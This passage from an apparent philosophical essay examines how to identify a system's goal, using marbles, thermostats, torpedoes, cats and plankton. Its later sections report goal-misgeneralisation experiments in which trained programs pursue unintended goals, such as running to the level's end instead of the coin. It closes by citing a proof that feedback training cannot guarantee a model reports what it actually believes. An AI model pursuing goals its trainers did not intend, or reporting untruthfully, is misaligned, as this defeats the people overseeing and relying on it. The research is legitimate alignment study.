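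Rajcic and Søgaard are equally doubtful about looking for goals inside a system. They trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained another program to tell which task a network had learned from its *weights*, the numbers that training adjusts. The program did no better than chance. They conclude that many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, so the goal can't be recognised from the weights. The result counts against the view that goals can be identified from a system's mechanism, though a network that sorts points hardly has a goal, and a better method might have succeeded. It counts much less against the invariance theorist, who could test each network on examples from both tasks and see which it sorted correctly.

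MacDermott and colleagues accept that their score measures the evidence of a goal that a set of variables provides, and that a low score does not prove the absence of a goal. Rajcic and Søgaard would rather place artificial agents in realistic simulations, vary the constraints, and watch for patterns such as persistence without first defining a goal. An invariance theorist would do something similar, except that she has to specify which outcome the agent keeps returning to in order to recognise persistence.

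## Whether a ball settling in a bowl has a goal

A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. If someone flicks it up the side, it rolls down again. It is plastic because it reaches the same end state from many starting points, and persistent because it returns there after a disturbance. It fails if the flick sends it over the rim, but a torpedo also fails if it is launched too far from its target ship. Yet hardly anyone thinks the marble has the goal of reaching the bottom.

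Nagel admitted that persistence and plasticity occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored". Bedau uses the name "equilibrium problem" for the task of excluding cases like the ball in the bowl. Nagel thought that if we accepted that the ball has a goal, the idea of a goal would apply to nearly everything and be useless. Bedau adds that broken systems would have the wrong goals. For example, if a thermostat's heater fails in winter, the room settles at the outside temperature and returns to it after someone briefly lights a stove, so we would have to say that the broken system aims at a cold room.

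Bedau also rejects the suggestion that a system has a goal only if people care about its end state. Organisms that nobody has discovered presumably have goals, and caring where a marble ends up does not give it one.

The marble resembles a thermostat quite closely. Suppose the bowl pushes the marble back with k units of force for each centimetre it is from the centre. A steady wind of force F then moves the marble until the two forces balance, at a distance

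x = F/k

For a thermostat that sets its heater in proportion to the gap, with gain G, target r and outside temperature d, the remaining gap is

r − y = (r − d)/(1 + G)

In both cases the error is proportional to the disturbance, and a steeper bowl has the same effect as a higher gain. Someone who saw only the disturbances and the final errors could not tell which system contained a controller.

### Orthogonality

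Sommerhoff and Nagel tried to exclude the marble from counting as goal-directed by requiring orthogonality. For Sommerhoff, this meant that the response and the environment could in principle vary independently. Nagel required that, at any given moment and within certain limits, the value of each variable be compatible with any values of the others.

The water in the blood meets this requirement. When the kidneys are removing 80 millilitres an hour, the muscles could be releasing 0, 20 or 90. Only some combinations keep the water content steady, so if the two rates keep matching, there must be an explanation. Nagel attributes the match to the way the body connects the organs.

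The marble seems different. If k is 1 and the marble is 2 centimetres from the centre, the force on it must be 2 units as long as the bowl and gravity stay the same. Physical law and the shape of the bowl fully explain why the force matches the displacement, and Mayr would have called the marble's descent teleomatic for a similar reason.

A pendulum shows that the result depends on which variables we choose. *Dynamical properties and mechanisms of metastability* (2023) describes the state of a rolling ball by its position and velocity, and describing the state of a pendulum's bob takes the same two numbers. Suppose the bob's acceleration is −4x − v, where x is its position and v is its velocity. The first term comes from gravity and the second from air resistance.

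| Position (cm) | Velocity (cm/s) | Acceleration (cm/s²) |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | −8 |
| 2 | 3 | −11 |
| 2 | −3 | −5 |
| −2 | 0 | 8 |

A pendulum's position and velocity are orthogonal, because we can give the bob any velocity at any position, but its displacement and restoring force are not, because the displacement determines the force. A defender of Nagel can reasonably insist that the relevant variables are displacement and restoring force, since velocity is only the rate at which the position changes and does not compensate for the displacement.

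But the same choice excludes the thermostat. With a target of 20 and a gain of 9, the heater adds 9 degrees when the room is at 19 and 18 degrees when it is at 18. While the wiring is in place, each room temperature allows only one heater output. Woodfield made this objection in 1976. A goal-directed system that works well matches its corrections to its disturbances, so the two cannot be independent.

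Nagel replied that the variables only need to be independent when the system isn't matching them to each other. His example was a Watt governor disconnected from its engine. Similarly, a heater disconnected from its thermostat can give out any amount of heat at any room temperature.

Bedau answers that we can dismantle a bowl too. If we slice off its sides, nothing brings the marble back to the centre. So the marble's return also depends on how the system is put together, not on laws of nature alone. This seems a sound objection to Nagel's wording, but a bowl and a governor may still differ in some other important way.

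### More complicated pendulums

Bedau tests several other conditions, mostly by adding parts to a pendulum. He thinks that none of these additions gives it a goal.

| Proposed condition | Bedau's counterexample |
|---|---|
| At least two independent variables govern the system | A pendulum hanging from a rubber band, whose length varies with the temperature |
| The system has at least two independent restoring forces | A pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet beneath it |
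| The restoring forces are independent but also coordinated | The kidneys and muscles, which fail the condition because each responds only to the water in the blood |
| The link between disturbance and correction is not simple and direct | A pendulum whose length depends on the number of vehicles on the Golden Gate Bridge |

The last condition comes from the philosopher Robert Van Gulick. Bedau's full counterexample to it also has a balloon, a second pendulum, and an electromagnet powered by a distant waterfall.

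The magnetic pendulum is a better counterexample than it looks. Suppose gravity pulls the bob back towards the centre with 1 unit of force per centimetre and the magnet with 2, while a steady wind pushes it away with 6. The bob settles 2 centimetres from the centre, where gravity supplies 2 units and the magnet 4. If the magnet weakens to 1 unit per centimetre, the bob drifts out to 3 centimetres, where each supplies 3 units. Gravity now supplies some of the force that the magnet supplied before, much as the muscles release more water when the kidneys speed up.

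Okasha calls orthogonality "somewhat obscure" and thinks no version of the system-property view both excludes cases like the marble and solves the view's other problems. This is partly why he looks for an inner representation of the goal.

### Whether the end must be good for something

In 1992 Bedau proposed instead that the marble lacks a goal because its return to the bottom need not be good for anything. A woodpecker's search for grubs, by contrast, benefits the woodpecker, and a governor benefits the people who use the engine. Bedau treats value as necessary but not sufficient for having a goal.

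Bedau says something can be good for a thing only if that thing has interests that don't depend on what anyone else wants. Water is good for a plant, which can do well or badly. A steady flow of water keeps a whirlpool going in a draining bath, but it isn't good for the whirlpool, because a whirlpool has no interests. He thinks biologists can find out what makes a plant flourish, so including value in an account of goals need not make goals a matter of opinion.

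Bedau's main evidence is a thought experiment about an animal whose organ of balance is a marble in a bowl, so that the animal stays upright if the marble stays at the bottom. The marble moves just as it would in any other bowl, but here it has a function and belongs to a system with a goal. He argues that the animal's complexity doesn't explain the difference, because a solar system can also be complex and contain a simple equilibrium system, yet have no goal.

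This comparison overlooks that the animal presumably moves its muscles when the marble rolls, while the solar system makes no corrections. The animal's corrections could explain why it has the goal of staying upright, whether or not staying upright is good for it. The marble, like a stag's antlers, has gained a function but not a goal of its own.

Testing Bedau's condition requires a system that makes corrections but benefits nobody, such as a thermostat still running in an abandoned building. Bedau allows, in a note, that it may be enough if someone once believed or intended that the behaviour would be valuable. The thermostat meets this looser condition, but Rosenblueth and Wiener's weapon, which hunts people its designer never meant to harm, is a harder case. The weapon seems to have a goal because it follows its targets when they move, even if killing them benefits nobody.

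*Agency, goal directedness, and the levels of biological organization* starts from self-maintenance instead. An organism can maintain itself for a time and reproduce, while a soup of the same molecules cannot. This capacity makes the organism at least a candidate for having goals. If having goals required this capacity, the marble would have no goal, but neither would the thermostat or the torpedo.

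### Attractors

Other writers start from the pattern the marble shares with organisms. In the mathematics of changing systems, the marble's resting state at the bottom of the bowl is an attractor, and its *basin of attraction* is the set of starting points that lead there. The Santa Fe Institute's *When is a basin of attraction like an octopus?* (2021) gives the example of a swinging pendulum, which comes to rest at its lowest point wherever it starts.

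*The ground of optimization* (Alex Flint, 2020) defines an *optimizing system* as one that tends to move from any state in a basin towards a smaller set of target states, and continues to do so despite perturbations. A ball in a valley qualifies, but rolling billiard balls do not, because moving one changes where they come to rest. A satellite does not qualify either, because a nudge leaves it in a new orbit. A capped bottle keeps its water in but also fails to qualify, because it would not bring back a drop that got out.

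Flint gives the example of a program that computes the square root of 2. It starts with an estimate x and repeatedly moves it a short way down the slope of the curve (x² − 2)². If someone changes the estimate from 1.2 to 3 while the program is running, the program still arrives at 1.414. The estimate moves downhill much as a marble does, so it would be hard to justify saying that the program has a goal but the marble doesn't. Flint writes that the first estimate can be any number, but the basin is smaller than that. From −1 the program goes to −1.414, and at 0, where the curve is level, it stops at once.

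Flint does not conclude that the ball has a goal. Flint treats goal-directed agents as a subset of optimizing systems, and classes a tree as an optimizing system but not a goal-directed agent. The ball and a robot also differ in *retargetability*, which is whether a microscopic change can give a system a new target and leave it just as robust. Altering a few memory cells could make a robot push a ball to the top of a valley instead of the bottom, but no such change makes a ball roll somewhere else by itself. A tree is in between, because changing the shape of its leaves would require altering the genes in all its cells.

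Retargetability helps explain why a thermostat with a dial seems more purposeful than a marble. But it can't be necessary for having a goal, because a moth flying to a light would still have the goal of reaching it even if no small change could redirect the moth.

Heylighen (2022), in *The Meaning and Origin of Goal-Directedness*, also identifies goals with attractors, but only with those that are far from equilibrium, meaning that the system needs a continuing flow of energy or material to stay as it is. A living body needs such a flow, but a ball at the bottom of a bowl does not. According to Cool, Hartl and colleagues (2026), in *Agnosiophobia in a virtual agent*, Heylighen excludes the ball because its return to the bottom does not show what we would intuitively see as goal-directedness.

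The restriction is not enough to match that intuition. A candle flame is far from equilibrium and regains its shape after a gust, yet Perry had good reason to say that it does not compensate. CLEA's *The Origins of Goal-Directedness*, a summary of work by Heylighen's research group, therefore also requires the system to be able to overcome a wide range of perturbations. This excludes convection cells, the circular currents that form in a liquid heated from below, because a slightly smaller temperature difference can destroy them. *Goal Directedness, Chemical Organizations, and Cybernetic Mechanisms* says that the system must choose its direction, or appear to, unlike a leaf in the wind. But the leaf is easier to exclude than the marble because it has no constant end state.

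Cool and colleagues would drop the restriction and place the ball and living things on one scale. They studied Lenia, a computer simulation in which each cell of a grid takes a value between 0 and 1 that changes with the values around it. Some patterns of cells keep their shape as they glide across the grid. They started four of these patterns at 360 headings in ten layouts, each containing regions from which the cells received no information. Nobody had designed the patterns to avoid anything, but three of them tended to turn away from these regions. The fourth usually died when it met one.

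When the experimenters placed small blank squares inside the patterns, many of the patterns recovered their shape but moved off in a different direction. Large turns occurred only after slow recoveries in which the shape became badly distorted. Lenia has no quantity that clearly corresponds to energy, so Heylighen's restriction would exclude these patterns however well they recovered.

The patterns keep their shape while their heading varies, but a marble in a long gutter behaves similarly. After a push, it returns to the bottom of the gutter but not to the same place along it. A fan at one end would also blow the marble away. The experiment is therefore better evidence for a single scale than for placing the patterns high on it.

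### A small degree of goal-directedness

McShea and Babcock grant the ball a minimal degree of goal-directedness, so their view needs an account of what a higher degree would be. *Defining optimization* explains why the lowest degree attracts little interest. It calls simple attractors "boring optimization", because people care about optimization that is unusual, surprising or impressive.

Flint compares a ball in a valley with the same ball accompanied by a robot whose goal is to get it to the bottom. A barrier across the slope stops the ball when it is alone, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint describes a continuous gradient between the two cases, where systems nearer the robot case overcome more kinds of perturbation.

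Watson (2023), in *Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems*, focuses on detours. A ball stops in the first dip it reaches, even if a deeper one lies beyond the next ridge. To reach the deeper dip, it would first have to go uphill in the right direction, as Romeo leaves the straight path to Juliet to get around a wall.

Momentum gives the ball a little of this ability. If it rolls down 10 centimetres into a dip, it can climb a 6-centimetre ridge on the other side, provided friction doesn't slow it too much, but if it rolls down only 5 centimetres, it stays in the dip. Watson treats momentum as a very small amount of information about the landscape, since it reflects only the direction the ball has been going. The ball loses this information when it turns back.

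Bedau objects that a pendulum and a woodpecker differ in kind, because making a pendulum more complex never gives it a goal. His examples show that complexity is the wrong measure, but a scale based on the disturbances a system can overcome would rank these cases sensibly. Linking a pendulum's length to traffic on a bridge does not help the bob get past any new obstacle, whereas adding a robot helps the ball get past many.

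A measure of goal-directedness would have to count kinds of disturbance, not just starting points. A marble in a bowl the size of a stadium has far more starting points than one in a teacup, but it is no more goal-directed. Using such a measure also requires deciding when two disturbances are of different kinds, which is the same difficulty Woodfield raised for Braithwaite's variancy.

### Holding the other parts still

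An experiment can show a difference between the marble and the thermostat that is not visible in their final errors. Suppose the outside temperature drops from 20 to 10 degrees and stays there. With a target of 20 and a gain of 9, the room cools to 19. If we hold the heater at its setting from before the drop, the room cools to 10, so the heater's adjustment keeps the room 9 degrees warmer.

A steady wind pushes the marble a short way up the side of the bowl and keeps it there. The bowl does not change when the marble moves, so we have nothing to hold constant. In most of Bedau's pendulums, the bob still returns if we hold the length of the rubber band or the strength of the magnet constant. But if we fix the arms of a Watt governor, a change in load alters the engine's speed much more than before.

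This test keeps what is right in orthogonality. The heater only needs a state of its own that an experimenter can override; it does not have to vary independently of the temperature while the wiring is in place. The test also gives a sensible result for the gliding vulture, which Rosenblueth and colleagues classed as passive. If its wings were fixed in one position, it could no longer steer towards the carcass.

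A harder case is a chemical buffer, such as a solution of a weak acid and its salt. If a chemist adds a little strong acid, ions from the salt react with most of it, and the acidity hardly changes. If those ions could not react, the acidity would change much more. The buffer therefore passes the test, although it settles into equilibrium as passively as the marble does. CLEA lists both buffering and negative feedback among the mechanisms that help a system withstand perturbations.

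We could exclude the buffer by also requiring the correcting part to draw on a separate supply of energy, as a heater and a kidney do. Or we could treat goal-directedness as a matter of degree and place the buffer slightly above the marble. Supporters of both views would predict the same acidity after each addition of acid, so further experiments on the buffer would not settle who is using the word "goal" correctly.

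## Failed pursuit, absent targets and rival descriptions of the goal

An observer can find the goal of a working thermostat by noting the temperature the room keeps returning to. But animals and machines often fail to reach their goals, and then there may be no constant outcome to note. Richard Taylor raised this problem in 1950, and Israel Scheffler developed it in 1959 and 1963. Tugby considers it the most serious difficulty for accounts like Nagel's.

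In the extreme case, the target does not exist. Chemists might spend years searching for a nonexistent element. Their search cannot be plastic in Braithwaite's sense, because plasticity requires at least two sets of conditions that lead to the goal, and there are none in the actual world. The feedback definition also fails to cover the search, because a nonexistent element sends no signals that could guide it.

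Scheffler suggested that Braithwaite could stop requiring the behaviour to reach its goal, but then it becomes hard to say which goal the behaviour has. His example is a cat that crouches at a mousehole from which nothing emerges. The crouch fits the goal of catching a mouse, but nothing that happens rules out the goal of catching a bird. Tugby imagines nights on which his baby son cried while both parents slept. The baby may have wanted milk, play or a cuddle, and nothing that followed settled which. If having a goal consists in a pattern of behaviour, there may be no fact about what he wanted for the parents to discover.

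### What the cat would have done

The obvious repair is to ask what would have happened if a mouse had come out. Sommerhoff's definition already covers values that the coenetic variable did not take, and Nagel described the kidneys by what they would do if the blood held more water. As Tugby formulates it, the simple analysis is that the cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if the cat would catch a mouse by persistent means if one appeared.

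This works well for many cases in which the target is absent. A homing torpedo in an empty sea reaches nothing, but it would turn towards an underwater loudspeaker playing a recording of a ship's engines, whereas a torpedo set to patrol in a circle would not.

Impossible targets are harder to account for. Thomas Hobbes spent years trying to construct a square with the same area as a given circle, using only a ruler and compasses. No one can succeed at this under any conditions, so we cannot identify Hobbes's goal by asking when he would have reached it. Dividing any angle into three equal parts is also impossible with those tools, so this test cannot distinguish Hobbes's goal from that of someone attempting it. The view that an inner representation fixes the goal has a clear advantage here.

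The simple analysis faces counterexamples even for ordinary targets. Tugby observes that philosophers had much the same problem when they tried to define dispositions, such as fragility, by what would happen in a test. In both debates, the counterexamples are of three kinds.

**The disposition vanishes when tested.** C. B. Martin described a live wire attached to a device that cuts the power the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live, but no current would flow if we tested it. Similarly, a cat waiting for a mouse would ignore it if the cat's owner offered salmon at the moment the mouse appeared. Lowell Nissen had already used cases like this against Nagel in 1981. One man wants to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating, and another person wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as he tried.

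**Something blocks the result.** A large enough pile of uranium is disposed to undergo a chain reaction, but boron rods can prevent this by absorbing the radiation, without changing the uranium. Douglas Ehring's 1984 example is a bird of prey that has the goal of killing but systematically misses its mark, so it usually wounds its prey without killing it. Tugby suggests that unusual shadows might be disorienting the bird.

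**Something else mimics the disposition.** A polystyrene dish isn't fragile, but the noise of striking it might annoy a bystander so much that he would tear it apart. Similarly, Ehring's bird persistently does things that end in a wound, so on the simple analysis, its goal is to wound. Scheffler's cat would likewise go after a bowl of cream if one appeared, so it seems to be crouching for cream.

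David Lewis proposed a repair for the first kind of case, which is to consider only tests in which the object keeps, for long enough, whatever inner property underlies its disposition. For the cat, this excludes the salmon, which changes the cat's state of mind. But it does not exclude the shadows or the cream, which leave that state unchanged. The repair is also hard to apply to a cat, because we would have to know which of its inner states to hold fixed, and we cannot choose "the ones that make it want a mouse" without using the idea we set out to define.

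### Removing the obstacles

In 1976 Woodfield considered a broader clause on Braithwaite's behalf: the behaviour would have ended in the goal if there had been no obstacles. This helps only if we know what counts as an obstacle. Scheffler also described a dog trapped in a cave and pawing at the door. If the door opened, the dog might still stay inside because of bitter cold, a bear or a thorn in its paw, and nobody could list every such reason.

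We could instead define an obstacle as anything that prevents the outcome, but this makes the clause trivial. In Braithwaite's notation, V is the set of conditions f under which the behaviour c(e, f) ends in the goal G. If we set aside every condition that prevents G, only the conditions in V remain, so the clause becomes

c(e, f) ends in G for every f in V

This is true by the definition of V, whatever G is. It is true even if G is the cat playing a sonata, because V is then empty and there are no conditions to check.

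Tugby finds a similar circularity in clauses about "ideal" conditions. Bitter cold outside the cave counts as less than ideal only because it changes what the dog is trying to do, so we need to know the dog's goal before we can say which conditions are ideal.

An experimenter can avoid both problems by listing the conditions in advance without mentioning a goal. For example, the door opens by 30, 60 or 90 centimetres, the air outside is between 5 and 25 degrees, and there is no food in sight. The dog could fail this test, so the claim that it would leave is not trivial. The experimenter can also use the same list for each rival goal. However, the result is then a finding about what this dog brings about in these conditions, not a definition of having a goal. Someone who wanted a definition will still ask why the experimenter chose these conditions.

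### Success in a suitable proportion of cases

Another way to handle exceptions is to tolerate some of them. Manley and Wasserman proposed that a thing has a disposition if it would show that disposition in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases, and Tugby counts this among the more promising recent ideas. Applied to goals, this means Nissen's man can still have the goal of unlocking the door if only one lock in fifty would scare him off.

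This works when interference is rare, but Ehring's bird fails almost every time. The required proportion of successes also varies from one goal to another. A cat that caught one mouse in five would still be hunting mice, whereas a thermostat that kept a room at the right temperature on one day in five would be useless. If we set the required proportion by asking how often a cat with that goal would succeed, the account becomes circular again. The measured proportion also depends on how we count cases. Listing many more kinds of frightening lock would lower the man's success rate without changing anything about him.

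A success rate can also favour the wrong goal. Suppose the cat at the mousehole would catch 20 of every 100 mice that came out, and would drink the cream 95 times out of 100 if someone put down a bowl. By success rate, cream looks like the better candidate for the cat's goal. But suppose also that from the sofa the cat would catch only 1 mouse in 100 and would still drink the cream 95 times out of 100.

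| | At the mousehole | On the sofa | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches a mouse that appears | 20% | 1% | 19 points |
| Drinks cream that appears | 95% | 95% | 0 points |

Crouching at the hole makes the cat much more likely to catch a mouse but no more likely to get cream, so although it would accept cream, it isn't crouching for it. This comparison seems a better answer to Scheffler than any threshold for success, and it doesn't depend on what the cat wants. It doesn't show whether the cat is waiting for a mouse in particular or for any small animal that lives in a hole. To test that, an experimenter would have to send a shrew out of the hole and observe how the cat responds.

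The comparison does not show that Ehring's bird aims to kill, because its strikes make wounds more likely but kills hardly any more likely. The bird's behaviour after a strike can help here. By Russell's first mark, action normally stops when the goal is reached. A bird that wants to kill should therefore strike again at a wounded animal, or do better when the shadows are gone. If the bird always left after wounding its prey, in every light and with every kind of prey, its behaviour would give us no reason to think that it wanted to kill. Anyone who insisted that it did would have to say what else made this true.

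### Giving up and making mistakes

If we watch what a system does after a failure, we assume that it will try again, but Okasha objects that people often give up. He also mentions a salmon whose home stream has dried up, so it has nothing to reach. He allows that asking about hypothetical behaviour may help, but he thinks behaviour leaves the goal so uncertain that it is better to look inside the system.

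Giving up can be evidence of a goal, though. Suppose a falcon abandons a chase sooner when its prey is far ahead or close to cover, and keeps going when the prey is tiring. When it stops then depends on its chance of a catch, which we would not expect if it were only exercising its wings. A person who drops a plan for no reason provides no such evidence, so Okasha's objection still applies to her.

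In *Mistakes in action*, Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025) argue that being able to go right or wrong is part of what makes an activity goal-directed. An action can go wrong by starting when the organism doesn't need it, failing to start when the organism does need it, coming too late, being too weak or too strong, or being aimed at the wrong thing. They contrast this approach with definitions based on persistence and plasticity.

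Their main example is blood clotting. Platelets, the cell fragments that help form a clot, have no receptors for injury. They respond to a sequence of three amino acids that repeats along the protein collagen, which they reliably meet when a blood vessel is damaged. Hill and colleagues call this sequence a *marker* for the injury. Because platelets respond to the marker rather than the injury, they can make mistakes. A clot may form where it should not and block an artery, or fail to form and let someone bleed to death. Mimicry similarly depends on two different things having similar markers.

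This account explains failure well once we know the goal. A bird that builds a nest too weak to hold its chicks was still building a nest, but did it badly. But calling something a mistake requires a standard, which Hill and colleagues take from what an organism must do to act effectively in its environment, especially to survive. We cannot use that standard to work out what Tugby's baby was crying for, because milk, play and cuddles are all good for babies. The standard also does not apply to a torpedo, because a torpedo has no needs.

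### Breaking the link between two outcomes

A system's goal can be as uncertain when it succeeds as when it fails. A torpedo that has sunk ten ships has also reached ten sources of engine noise. Sinking a ship and reaching a source of engine noise are *coextensive outcomes*, meaning that they have always occurred together in the conditions observed, so either could be the goal. More launches against ordinary ships will not show which one it is.

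To find out, we can break the link between the two outcomes and see which one stays constant. This is Powers's test for a controlled variable, with the disturbance chosen so that the system cannot keep both candidates constant. We could tow a loudspeaker past a ship with its engines off. If the torpedo goes to the loudspeaker wherever the two are, it pursues the noise. If it goes to the silent ship, it pursues something that usually comes with the noise. If it travels in circles, we have learned little, because its guidance may not work in the new situation.

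The outcomes are similarly linked for Wright's freshwater plankton, because the water's brightness, its oxygen supply and the danger from predators may all change together during the day. Suppose the light halves with each metre of depth and the plankton stay where the brightness is 10 units. They should be 3 metres down when the surface brightness is 80, and 1 metre down when it is 20. Now suppose an experimenter shines a lamp on the water at night, raising the surface brightness to 80 without changing the oxygen. The plankton should move to 3 metres if they follow the light, but stay where they are if they follow the oxygen.

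Okasha accepts that light is the main cue to which real plankton respond, even though the benefit is probably escape from predators. Under a lamp in a tank without predators, sinking keeps the light reaching the plankton constant but makes them no safer.

We could describe the same experiment in the terms that Hill and colleagues use for clotting. Light would then be a marker for danger, the goal would be safety, and the plankton under the lamp would be making a mistake. This shows that the separation test is biased towards treating the marker as the goal. A system can respond only to what it detects, so if we break the link between a marker and what it stands for, the system will still respond to the marker. By this test, platelets have the goal of forming clots wherever they meet the right amino acids, even when there is no bleeding.

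For the plankton, it seems better to accept this result and say that the goal is a certain level of light and the function is safety. If they stay at 3 metres for as long as the lamp is on, they are not treating the dive as an error. But suppose another species could smell fish as well as detect light, and came back up when the lamp was on but the water did not smell of fish. The more independent signs of danger an animal combines, the harder it is to fool, and the more reason we have to say that it is avoiding predators rather than any one sign of them.

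### A coin at the end of the level

The problem is easier to isolate in programs trained by rewards, because experimenters know exactly which outcomes went together during training. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a video game called CoinRun, in which the player starts at the left of each level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end, next to a wall, and the program received a reward only for reaching it. When the experimenters moved the coin, the program still dodged the obstacles skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

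Failures of this kind are called "goal misgeneralisation". The program keeps its skills in a new setting but pursues a goal its trainers did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still uses the moved coin as an example.

Moving the coin did not settle whether the program was heading for the end wall or just going right, so Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable. The program reached it 114 times and went straight through every time.

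| Possible goal | Coin at the end | Coin moved | Permeable wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Fits | Does not fit | Already excluded |
| Reach the end wall | Fits | Fits | Does not fit |
| Go as far right as possible | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Get as far as possible from the start | Fits | Fits | Fits |

One could distinguish the last two goals by starting the program near the right-hand end of a level that also extends far to the left.

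The permeable wall also raised a problem for the idea of looking inside a system when its behaviour leaves the goal unclear. One part of the program estimates how much reward to expect in each situation. Its estimates were highest beside the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to them. Anyone who read the goal from these estimates would have expected the program to stop at the wall. A defender of inner representations could fairly reply that the estimates help train the program but do not choose its moves, so they were the wrong place to look. But we needed to observe the program's behaviour to find this out.

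Counting successes can also make a program seem to pursue a target when it may not. In *CoinRun* (2023), a follow-up experiment, a program with the standard training got the coin in 59.13% of levels after the coin had moved. A program that ignored the coin would have run into it 55.50% of the time, and the trained program's skill at staying alive could explain the small difference.

The goal a program acquires depends on how often its training separates the candidate goals. When Langosco and colleagues put the coin in a random place in just 2% of the training levels, the program became much more likely to go for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) similarly reports that a program trained with coins scattered over only the last fifth of each level pursued them wherever they were.

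*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) defines which situations can distinguish two goals. In one of the paper's environments, a simulated mouse gets a reward for reaching cheese, which is nearly always in the corner of a maze. A maze does not distinguish the goal of reaching the cheese from the goal of reaching the corner if every best route to the corner is also a best route to the cheese.

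This definition is one-sided. Suppose the cheese is on the only route to the corner. A mouse heading for the corner gets the cheese as quickly as possible, so rewards for cheese give it no reason to change. But if the run did not end at the cheese, an observer could still tell the goals apart, because a mouse that wanted only cheese would have no reason to continue to the corner. A situation that is useless for training can therefore still help to test which goal the mouse has.

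Abdel Sadek and colleagues also prove that ordinary training can leave the wrong goal in place if situations that distinguish it from the right one are too rare. If only 1% of mazes have the cheese away from the corner, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1% of the possible reward on average. Training that only guarantees a result within 1% of the best cannot rule out this behavior. In two of their three environments, programs kept pursuing the wrong goal until about 10% of the training levels separated it from the right one, while in the third, 1% was enough.

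A different method selects the levels in which the program falls furthest short of the best possible result. These tend to be the ones that separate the goals, so the program trains on more of them. In the maze with cheese in the corner, every tested version of this method produced the right goal when 1% of the original levels separated the two. The method is less reliable when such levels are rarer or when its estimate of the best possible result is wrong. In one environment, a version that relied on such an estimate did worse than ordinary training.

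A program's later choices between two candidate goals can be predictable even when training never separated them. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained 108 programs to find an object of a particular shape and colour, such as a red cross, in a maze. Most of the programs were then trained on a second object. Brown and Young tested each program in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For each program, they gave every object a single score based on three-quarters of the pairs. In about 90% of the remaining pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object the program would choose more often.

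Shape usually mattered more than colour. But Langosco and colleagues had found the opposite with a program trained to reach a yellow line, which chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. So we cannot yet assume that programs will favour one kind of feature over another. Brown and Young also found that preferences from the first round of training persisted after the second, even for features that the second object lacked. Two programs equally good at finding the same object may therefore choose differently in a test because of what they learned earlier.

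These results make it doubtful that a program trained on red crosses must have either redness or the cross shape as its goal. It may pursue both to different degrees, and a test that makes it choose between them measures which it pursues more strongly.

### Earlier and later steps in one chain

Candidate goals are especially hard to separate when one leads to the other. Okasha considers a chain b → g → c, in which a behaviour b causes g, which causes c. Choosing one effect in such a chain as "the" function of a trait is partly a matter of convention, because c can benefit the organism only if g does too. He thinks the same is probably true of choosing "the" goal.

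A cat's crouching leads to catching a mouse, which leads to eating it. An experimenter can separate the catch from the meal by feeding the cat beforehand or by taking away every mouse it catches. If the cat keeps hunting in both cases, it seems to hunt for the sake of the catch, and if it stops in both, it seems to hunt for food. But a cat that hunts for food will also keep hunting until it learns that its mice are always taken away, and a cat that hunts for the catch may be too sleepy to hunt after a meal.

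Programs can confuse means and ends in the same way. Langosco and colleagues trained one in mazes with keys and chests, where each chest took one key to open and only opening chests brought a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so another key was always useful. When tested with twice as many keys as chests, the program routinely collected all the keys before opening the last chests, although half the keys were useless.

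A language model did better in a similar test. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) had one navigate a grid to a goal square, one step at a time. Its performance did not change significantly when they reflected or rotated the grid or swapped the start with the goal. When a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key first. When they removed the door but left the key, the model picked up the key in only 17% of runs. So the model mostly treated the key as a means of reaching the goal, but the key still attracted it somewhat, since 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key.

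One sensible rule is that the goal is the latest step in the chain whose failure changes what the system does. A thermostat responds if the room gets cold, but not if the people in it are still uncomfortable at 20 degrees, so its goal is the temperature, not their comfort. A rat that stops pressing a lever when the food becomes repulsive is pursuing more than the delivery of a pellet. The rule leaves some choices to convention, such as whether the cat's goal is to close its jaws on the mouse or to have the mouse in its jaws, but these choices matter little.

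The goal we identify with this rule still depends on which perturbations we have tried. Before anyone moved the coin, "reach the coin" described the program's behaviour perfectly, and "reach the end wall" did so until the wall became permeable. A wider range of perturbations excludes more candidates, but it can also prevent the system from reaching any candidate goal, or teach it a new one during the test. We can avoid teaching it a new goal by withholding rewards during the test, as Adams and Dickinson did with their rats.

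Arghal and colleagues cite a 2016 proof that experiments can in principle identify an agent's goal if the observer can design the environments, the agent's surroundings are fully observable, and the agent always acts optimally, even in environments that are new to it. Few real systems meet these conditions. Some pairs of goals cannot be distinguished by any feasible test. Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) similarly prove in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* that training with feedback on behaviour alone cannot guarantee a program that reports what it believes rather than what people would judge to be true.
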